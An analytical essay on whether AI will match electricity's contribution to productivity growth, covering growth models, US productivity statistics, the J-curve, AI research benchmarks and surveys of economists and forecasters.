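*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links, the economists' term for tasks that hold back the rest. But many economists who forecast explosive growth also include weak links in their models. They differ from Jones and Tonetti mainly in how fast they expect machines to take over the remaining tasks.

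*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the model reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances quickly enough.

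The two models share most of their structure but give very different answers, six years and more than 75 years. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the American economy since 1950, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent progress in AI. Each choice has an obvious weakness. The first assumes that AI will replace people about as gradually as tractors and spreadsheets did. The second extends a few years of extraordinary progress in one industry to an economy where people still have to build factories and run clinical trials.

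Jones and Tonetti also considered faster paths. The fastest assumes that machines everywhere improve as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than even this scenario assumes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that keep the feedback going. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and greater capability lets each of them do more kinds of task. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need human researchers. If only capability improves, AI can do every task, but the number of AI researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress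 accelerates when doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the result. For the economy as a whole, Bloom's estimate implies only about a third of a doubling, so the argument for a rapid acceleration depends on AI research having much higher returns than research in general.

No one has reliable figures for this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers only judgements, and these are about AI progress, not economic growth. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a chance of about 50% that, once AI can do its own research, better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The estimate is about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips.

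*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to estimate whether the feedback through the wider economy is strong enough to sustain itself. They also don't know how returns to research behave when growth is far from its usual steady rate, which is the situation these models describe. The paper proposes surveys and field experiments inside the leading AI companies to get better estimates.

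## What adoption and productivity data show so far

American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–19. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and by 2.1% over the year to that quarter. Most economists who have tried to separate AI from other causes find that it has contributed little so far. If AI did cause most of the increase in average growth since 2019, it has already matched electricity's best decade.

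### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these growth rates for private American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The agency now puts US labour productivity growth at 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. The revision to the 2024 figure alone is nearly as large as the 0.23 percentage points a year that Bakker and colleagues credited to electricity in the 1920s.

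TFP growth was 0.4 percentage points higher in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and labour productivity growth was 0.7 points higher. To match electricity's contribution in the 1920s, AI would have to account for slightly more than half of either increase, which is 0.23 points of TFP growth or, if Crafts and Woltjer's estimate is right, 0.37 points of labour productivity growth. This assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its 2007–19 rate. If it would have slowed further, AI's contribution could be larger than the increase.

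The increase looks bigger when compared with the 2010s alone, when productivity grew by 1.1% a year. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Robert Gordon cited that figure when he bet against Erik Brynjolfsson, who predicted that growth would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. Brynjolfsson will now win if growth averages about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. But a win would prove little about AI, because the bet covers growth from any cause.

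### Other explanations for the increase

The timing of the pickup in productivity counts against AI as its main cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far.

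Labour hoarding after the pandemic is one likely factor. Employers who had struggled to hire kept more workers than they needed, and output per hour rose as they let the extra workers go. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that slower growth in labour input could explain the whole increase since 2022, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Across industries, labour hoarding predicted faster productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI use had a statistically significant effect. However, a comparison over so few years could easily miss an effect as small as electricity's.

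Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjust total factor productivity (TFP) for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Huxiu reports that this measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by 2.5%. The bank's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a long period of fast productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. Given only the data up to 1997, the same model would have been inconclusive about the computer boom, which was already under way. The low probability for TFP is therefore weak evidence against an AI boom.

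Capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked, may explain why the two measures differ. The San Francisco Fed economists suggest that AI investment has given workers better tools without yet making the economy more efficient overall. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the gain to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, capital grew by 2.7% in both 2024 and 2025, about as fast as in the preceding years. Capital per hour rose quickly in 2024 largely because hours worked had stopped growing.

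Building data centres affects GDP separately from using AI, though the two effects are easy to confuse. Estimates of its share of American growth in 2025 range from 92% to about zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The high estimates count all the spending, while the low ones subtract imported chips and servers, which count towards other countries' output.

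*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the AI boom's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. GDP was only about 0.3% higher as a result, or 0.6% including the extra spending that came from higher share prices. Most of this gain would disappear if the boom ended, and it is weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity over the century.

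Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, also sees signs that using AI has raised productivity, but calls them debatable and "not large". In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he said that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Spread over six and a half years, that is about 0.08 points a year.

### Differences between industries

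If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's average growth since 2010 was 7.7%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

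If that one sector produces about 5% of output, the extra 6 points added about 0.3 points to national growth in output per worker, not far below the 0.37 points electricity added in the 1920s. But this estimate covers a single year, and the sector includes data centres. A company that fills a building with servers and hires few people to run it raises the sector's output per worker whether or not its customers benefit.

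Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption tended to have faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national increase. Their bulletin for the Kansas City Fed (2026) ranks industries from weakest to strongest and shows that all of the net gain came from the strongest industries, which make up roughly 36% of the economy.

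Innovative industries may adopt AI first, so economists writing for the St. Louis Fed compared each industry's productivity growth since the release of ChatGPT with its own trend in 2015–19. Growth sped up most where workers reported saving the most time with AI, according to Keynes in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of growth rates, but it relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* reports a positive effect in its main model, but a less robust one under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

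Productivity gains from AI are much clearer on particular tasks than across the economy. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, but no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) suggests that bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm's work may explain part of the difference.

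### Adoption compared with electrification

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet at a similar stage. By November 2025, 41% of American workers were using it at work, up from 31% a year earlier.

Fewer firms than workers report using AI. Keynes reports that the share of firms was still below 20% towards the end of 2025, and Soto and colleagues show that it has since risen in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. The figures differ partly because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to adopt AI. Workers can also use a chatbot without their employer's involvement. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all.

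By the share of people who have used it at all, AI is far ahead of where electricity was at the same age. Edison's first New York power station opened in 1882. At the end of 2026, AI is four years old counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or 14 counting from AlexNet in 2012, so the matching years for electricity are 1886 and 1896. Even in 1899, according to Paul David's 1990 study, electric lighting had reached 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

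Much of that lead comes from existing infrastructure. A household that wanted electric light in 1899 needed a power line to the house and wiring inside it, whereas most people who try a chatbot already own the phone or computer they use it on. Occasional chatbot use is also a poor comparison for running a factory's machines on electric motors.

The share of work that involves each technology is a closer comparison. American workers used AI in just under 6% of their working hours, according to Realtid's *AI lyfter inte produktiviteten*, which draws on an analysis in *The Economist*. Electric motors supplied a similar share of factory power in 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened. AI reached that share three years after ChatGPT, or 13 years after AlexNet. By this measure AI has spread faster than electricity, but the lead is large only if the count starts with ChatGPT. The comparison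 still favours AI somewhat, because AI may do only a few minutes of the work in an hour when someone uses it.

Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power by 1919, 37 years after the first power station opened. To match that pace, AI would have to be used in half of all working hours by 2049, counting from AlexNet, or by 2059, counting from ChatGPT.

The share of hours can also be used to roughly estimate AI's effect on output. If AI raises productivity in that 6% of hours by 14%, as in the customer service study that Acemoglu used, and labour makes up 57% of costs, the gain is 0.06 × 0.14 × 0.57, or about 0.5%. Realtid reports an estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points so far, similar to Furman's.

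### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for these small numbers is that firms are still reorganising to use AI and haven't yet seen most of the benefit. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to work out how to reorganise it around AI. The firm sells 5% less, but its employees work the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. The five are developing a better way to run the firm, but national statistics mostly don't count this valuable work as output. If the new methods later let the firm sell 10% more than it originally did, its measured productivity rises above where it started. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity over time dips and then rises, like a J.

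In growth accounting, the error has two parts:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − *i* × (growth of hidden investment − growth of measured output) + *u* × growth of hidden capital.

Hidden investment is work the statistics miss, such as training and redesign, and *i* is its share of output. Hidden capital is what that work builds up over time, and *u* is the share of income it earns. Suppose hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year while measured output grows by 2%. This lowers measured TFP growth by 0.56 percentage points. If hidden capital earns 1% of income and grows by 10% a year, it adds back only 0.1 points. Years later, hidden investment might grow no faster than output, while hidden capital earns 4% of income and grows by 8% a year. Measured TFP growth would then be 0.32 points too high, because part of the apparent gain is a return on the earlier investment.

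Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Later data weakened his argument. He had cited fourth-quarter economic growth of 3.7%, but official figures released in February put it at 1.4%, according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, and the latest estimate of productivity growth for 2025 is 2.3%. The economist Alex Imas still came round to a similar view in March in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after a large upward revision to the national data.

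Brynjolfsson and Rock co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so both have a financial interest in the question. Rock thinks today's figures probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to affect them. If so, the present increase would count towards AI's total for the century, but it would be little evidence of the effects of generative AI, which is what most people now mean by AI.

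The theory can be hard to test because it predicts weak productivity at first, which is also what one would expect if AI had no effect. Other data could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If the J-curve is right | If AI has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI early and reorganised | Their productivity dips, then overtakes that of similar firms | It never overtakes that of similar firms |
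| Staff time spent on training and redesign | It rises first, and productivity rises a few years later | It rises and falls without a later gain |
| Industries with high and low exposure to AI | The gap in productivity growth widens after the investment | The gap stays on its old trend |

The first comparison would be the most convincing, especially if researchers could match firms that were equally productive before they adopted AI. Furman's description of American firms somewhat supports the J-curve. He says that most have not used AI on any real scale, that some have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI but don't yet know how to use it, and that perhaps 10% have learned how and gained considerably. This is an informed impression, and he did not present a systematic comparison of firms.

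On the third comparison, Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, but that the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure industries have been fairly steady. So far this fits either explanation. If the gap in growth is still no wider ten years after firms began investing heavily, the J-curve explanation will be much less plausible.

### What the job studies imply about size

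Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarise both studies in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and note that something other than AI may therefore have caused the declines.

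Even if AI caused the entire 13% decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, the effect on the whole economy would be small. If this age group makes up 7% of the workforce and a fifth of them work in those occupations, the decline equals 0.18% of all jobs. If firms produced as much as before without those workers, national output per worker would see a one-time rise of about 0.2%. This is consistent with other research showing a broadly stable mix of occupations, and with Furman's estimate of a total gain of about 0.5 points.

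### Whether AI is speeding up research

AI could contribute far more through research than through the savings from everyday use. Under the estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others, a lasting 32% increase in effective research effort would eventually raise TFP by 9.2%, as much as electricity did over 40 years.

Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Their examples include a 2026 result by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research.

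AI can now contribute to some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check many proofs and nobody has to run an experiment. Drug development and other fields that depend on physical experiments may gain much less.

Research on AI itself lies between these cases, because the experiments run on computers but can be expensive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended tasks, with a fixed coding agent carrying out the work. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

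Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder problem by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

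The two tests are compatible because a model can be very good at choosing the next experiment within a well-defined task and still be poor at finding a new approach. Better choices alone would let a laboratory learn more from the same computers, which amounts to more research effort. We don't know whether AI has raised effective research effort by anything close to 32% across medicine, engineering and the other sciences. New methods also take years to reach production, so even a large increase in 2026 would have had little time to affect TFP.

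### What early data imply for 2100

The early contribution of a general-purpose technology has been a poor guide to its later one. Extending steam's 1800–30 rate to 1850–70 would have produced a forecast off by a factor of about 20, and extending electricity's 1899–1919 rate to the 1920s would have produced one off by a factor of almost four.

Today's data should change a long-range forecast only slightly. Suppose someone starts with a 60% probability that AI will match electricity by 2100. They think a small effect at this stage is 80% likely if AI will match electricity and 95% likely if it won't. Seeing a small effect lowers their probability to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.38), or about 56%.

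How much AI's contribution still has to grow to match electricity's depends on the definition. Crafts and Woltjer's figures put electricity's total contribution at 8.1%. If AI has added 0.5 points so far, it needs to add about 0.10 points a year until 2100 to match that total, only slightly more than the 0.08 points a year that Furman's estimate implies since 2019. To match electricity's best decade, AI would have to add 0.37 points a year, nearly five times its rate since 2019.

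## Surveys that ask for growth rates

Economists in the most detailed survey on the subject expect American TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5% by the late 2040s. If AI caused the whole increase, its total contribution would match electricity's 9.2% by about 2050. Karger and colleagues, who ran the survey, describe these forecasts as close to historical trends. Growth can stay close to trend and still match electricity's contribution because electricity added only a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

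### How the survey worked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey. About half of the AI experts worked at companies that build or apply AI, and the rest studied AI policy at think tanks. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the experts received $100 an hour.

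Participants first gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

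An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely people used it, so a participant could expect rapid progress and still think laws or slow-moving firms would delay its effects. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The other groups' averages for rapid progress ranged from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public.

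Participants then forecast the economy under each scenario and gave an unconditional forecast, which reflects everything they believe about AI and the rest of the world. The growth rates are five-year averages, so "2030" means roughly 2025–29 and "2050" means 2045–49.

### What the participants expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts, adjusted for who took part.

| Measure | Recent value | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, slow AI progress | 2050, moderate | 2050, rapid |
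|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| TFP growth, % a year | 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Labour productivity growth, % a year | 1.94 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Adults working or seeking work, % | 62.6 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |

Growth of 3.5% under rapid progress would be fast but not unprecedented. American GDP grew by about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973. TFP growth of 2.5% would be more unusual, since Karger and colleagues put the postwar average at around 2%. It would also fall just inside the 2.4% to 4% range that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define as transformative.

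AI experts expect faster growth than economists do. Their median forecast for GDP growth in 2050 is 3.0% a year, or 5.3% with rapid AI progress. The superforecasters' medians are 2.5% and 4.0%, and the public's are 2.8% and 4.5%. All of these are far below the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

Individual participants were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario. Each gave a central figure, a low figure that they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. For 2050, the median low and high figures were 1% and 7% among economists, and 2.3% and 9.3% among AI experts.

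Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves within each group. The result gives a rough probability that GDP growth will average more than 10% a year in the late 2040s:

| Group | Unconditional | Under rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

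Some of these probabilities are probably too low. The fitted curves are bell-shaped, so they fit poorly for someone who expects 3% growth but sees a small chance of 15%. The AI experts gave rapid progress a 16% chance, so that scenario alone should contribute about 0.16 × 10.4% = 1.7% to the overall probability, more than the unconditional estimate of 1.4%. The 10.4% also looks low, because a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10% growth under rapid progress, which by itself implies a chance of about one in eight (12.5%).

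### Why capable AI changes the forecasts so little

The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median forecast for GDP growth barely rises. In their written comments, the economists most often explained this by delay, pointing out that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

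Delay is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030 but a weaker one for 2050. By then, 28 years will have passed since ChatGPT and 38 since AlexNet, and electricity's main boost came after about 40. The economists also expect AI to spread about as fast as electric motors did in factories. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050.

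The steady GDP forecast also implies some improvement in productivity. If the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.6% to 58.3% over 25 years, the number of workers grows almost 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the adult population, so output per worker has to grow faster to keep GDP growing at 2.5%. Karger and colleagues found two other forecasts of GDP growth for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' 2.5% is similar to past growth but about a percentage point above these projections.

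Some of the fall in participation is due to an ageing population rather than AI. The slow and rapid scenarios differ by 4.2 percentage points in 2050, or roughly 10 million people. That is a large change, but far from the near-total withdrawal from work that Garfinkel thought possible. However, averaging the economists' curves gives about a 14% chance that participation will be much lower, below 45%, in 2050 if progress is rapid.

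The economists who expected the fastest growth also expected the lowest labor force participation. About a quarter of those surveyed forecast GDP growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 in that scenario was 47%, compared with 58% for the other economists.

### Comparing the forecasts with electricity

Karger and colleagues did not compare their results with electricity's contribution, so the totals below are calculated from their medians. The economists forecast TFP growth of 1.2% a year in 2030 and 1.5% in 2050, which is 0.23 and 0.53 percentage points above the recent rate of 0.97%. If the excess rises steadily between those dates, it averages 0.38 points a year, and over 25 years it adds up to 0.38 × 25 = 9.5%.

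This is slightly more than the 9.2% that Bakker and colleagues' estimate implies for electricity, and 50 years of the century would still be left. The forecast also passes most versions of the test based on electricity's best decade. The excess in 2030 happens to equal Bakker and colleagues' 0.23 points for the 1920s, and the excess in 2050, 0.53 points, is more than twice that. The forecast falls short only of Crafts's older estimate of 0.98 points.

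A forecast could serve as the baseline instead of the recent growth rate. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects TFP to grow by 0.82% a year in 2025–29 and 1.1% a year in the late 2040s, according to Karger and colleagues. Each group's own growth forecast for a scenario of slow AI progress could also be used.

| Group | Total by 2050 above the recent rate | Above the Congressional Budget Office's projection | Above the group's own forecast for slow progress |
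|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 9.5% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| AI experts | 12.0% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

The first two baselines give nearly the same totals, but the totals differ greatly between groups. The superforecasters' medians imply almost no extra productivity, a total of 0.8%. For that total to reach 9.2% by 2100, AI would have to add about 0.17 percentage points a year in the second half of the century.

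None of these columns measures AI's contribution exactly. New medicines or cheaper energy could also raise TFP growth, while the trade wars and political instability that the economists mentioned could offset part of what AI adds.

The last column comes closest to isolating AI, because the same people's views about trade and politics affect both forecasts and mostly cancel out. But the column leaves out whatever AI adds in the slow scenario, where AI is already a capable assistant. The economists' 7.5% therefore probably underestimates the AI contribution they expect, yet it is only slightly below electricity's total.

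The total is also imprecise because the survey included so few economists. The 95% confidence intervals for their medians run from 1.0% to 1.5% for 2030 and from 1.2% to 1.7% for 2050. The low ends give a total of about 3%, and the high ends give about 16%.

The labour productivity forecasts provide a check. They are 0.06 percentage points above the recent rate in 2030 and 0.56 points above it in 2050, which adds up to about 7.8%, close to Crafts and Woltjer's comparable total of 8.1% for electricity. However, the labour productivity total should have been higher than the TFP total, because labour productivity includes capital deepening. Many participants wrote that spending on data centres would make capital unusually important, but the median forecasts don't reflect this, probably because people gave round numbers and answered each question separately.

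The forecast for AI use implies a gain of about the same size. Suppose AI assists with 40% of working hours in 2050 and saves 40% of the labour in those hours, the saving Aghion and Bunel assumed for the tasks AI affects. Since labour is 0.57 of costs, the gain is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 9.1%. With Acemoglu's saving of 27%, the gain is 6.2%.

### From a median to a probability

A median forecast is the middle of the group's central forecasts and leaves out each person's uncertainty, so a median just above the threshold does not mean that economists think AI will probably match electricity. Karger and colleagues asked for low and high figures for GDP growth but not for TFP growth, so the survey gives no direct probability of passing a TFP threshold.

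The missing information matters little when the median is close to the threshold. The economists' median of 9.5% is close to the 9.2% threshold, so someone who shared that central forecast would put the chance of reaching it at about 50%, however uncertain they were. The superforecasters' median of 0.8% is far below the threshold, so the chance depends heavily on how uncertain they are. The chance of reaching 9.2% by 2050 is about 5% if their uncertainty about the total has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and about 20% if it is 10 points.

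The scenario forecasts allow another estimate. Measured against the recent growth rate, the economists' medians imply a total by 2050 of 2% under slow progress, 17% under moderate progress and 32% under rapid progress. The threshold of 9.2% lies between slow and moderate, and the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 points within each scenario, the chance of passing is about 24% with slow progress, 78% with moderate progress and 99% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives

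0.39 × 24% + 0.47 × 78% + 0.14 × 99% ≈ 60%.

This is the chance of an electricity-sized rise in TFP from any cause by 2050, and it depends on an assumed standard deviation. Even so, it suggests that the economists' answers are consistent with a probability of roughly 50% to 60%.

The same method gives the superforecasters about a 45% probability of passing, which is surprising because their unconditional forecast implied only 20% with the same standard deviation. Their totals are 0.8% under slow progress, 10.8% under moderate progress and 28.3% under rapid progress, and they gave a 55% chance that progress would be moderate or rapid.

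The two figures cannot both be good summaries of what superforecasters believe. Superforecasters were the only group whose most common reason for their TFP forecasts was the historical rate, so many of them may have started from about 1% and adjusted too little for the AI progress they expected. Or they may have thought less carefully about the scenarios than about the main forecast. Either way, the 0.8% figure is weak evidence that superforecasters consider an electricity-sized effect unlikely.

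### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Forecasters could disagree this much because they expect different AI, or different results from the same AI.

Cunningham, who collected the published forecasts, thinks they differ mostly because forecasters expect different AI, not because they disagree about economics. He argues in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that most academic forecasts assume AI's capabilities will not grow. That is roughly true of the task-based estimates, such as Acemoglu's. By contrast, a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh assumes AI can do every task within 20 years and produces growth of about 18% a year.

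Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by asking people to forecast growth under the same scenarios. They divided the variance of the economists' GDP forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
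| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts. The rest is disagreement between people, nearly all of it about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a summary that puts it at 5.2%, but that figure combines the last two rows, and most of it is each person's own uncertainty about the future of AI.

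Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability predicted GDP growth of 2.6% for 2030, and the rest predicted 2.2%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group's median forecast was 3.3% and the second's was 3.5%, so the economists who most expected powerful AI did not expect more growth from it than the others did.

The method has weaknesses, however. Two people who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured quite different machines, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the problem is small, because the written comments described fairly similar futures. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it at least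 60%. But their median forecasts for growth in 2030 differ by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so combining them probably changes the result only slightly.

A more serious limitation is that the result depends on how much growth people expect from rapid progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points when both think it would add 1 point to growth, but by about 2 points when both think it would add 16, as in a model like Korinek and Suh's. The surveyed economists expect a small effect, so disagreement about the chance of rapid progress can't contribute much to the spread of their forecasts. It could be the main source of the spread among people who expect a very large effect.

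Cunningham may therefore be right about the published models, and Karger and colleagues about the economists they surveyed. The survey shows, as the published forecasts could not, that many economists would expect moderate growth even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Better results on tests of AI's abilities might do little to change their minds, but clear productivity gains across whole industries could do more.

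Whether AI matches electricity still depends heavily on its capabilities. The difference in growth between slow and moderate progress is small compared with the whole range of possible growth rates, but it raises the economists' median total from 2% to 17%, past the threshold.

### How far to trust the answers

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. They removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The response rate was 70% among superforecasters, but the researchers recruited them through existing connections.

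The 69 economists who agreed to spend eight hours on the survey differed from the full invitation list. Sixty per cent worked in Europe, compared with 41% of the list. About a quarter had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners.

To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists who were underrepresented by experience and continent. The largest weight was about 13 times the smallest, so a few people had considerable influence on the medians. Reweighting lowered the economists' forecast for GDP growth in 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. It lowered participation in the same scenario from 58% to 55%, a change nearly as large as the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios. The unconditional forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.5%.

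Weights can make the sample resemble the invitation list in age or location, but they can't correct for differences in opinion. The forecasts are too high if economists who find AI unimportant were less willing to spend a day thinking about it, and too low if those who expect the most from AI were too busy working on it to take part. The response rate alone does not show which is more likely.

Participants saw a chart of historical data beside each question, and Karger and colleagues say this may have made them rely too much on the past. The answers about household income also suggest that the way a question presents numbers affects the answers. The economists' median forecast was that the typical household's income would rise by only 16% after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050. GDP growing by 2.5% a year would rise by 85% in 25 years. Population growth and greater inequality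 would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel has asked leading economists whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Agreement that productivity will rise doesn't show whether the effect will be as large as electricity's, since even Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year is an increase.

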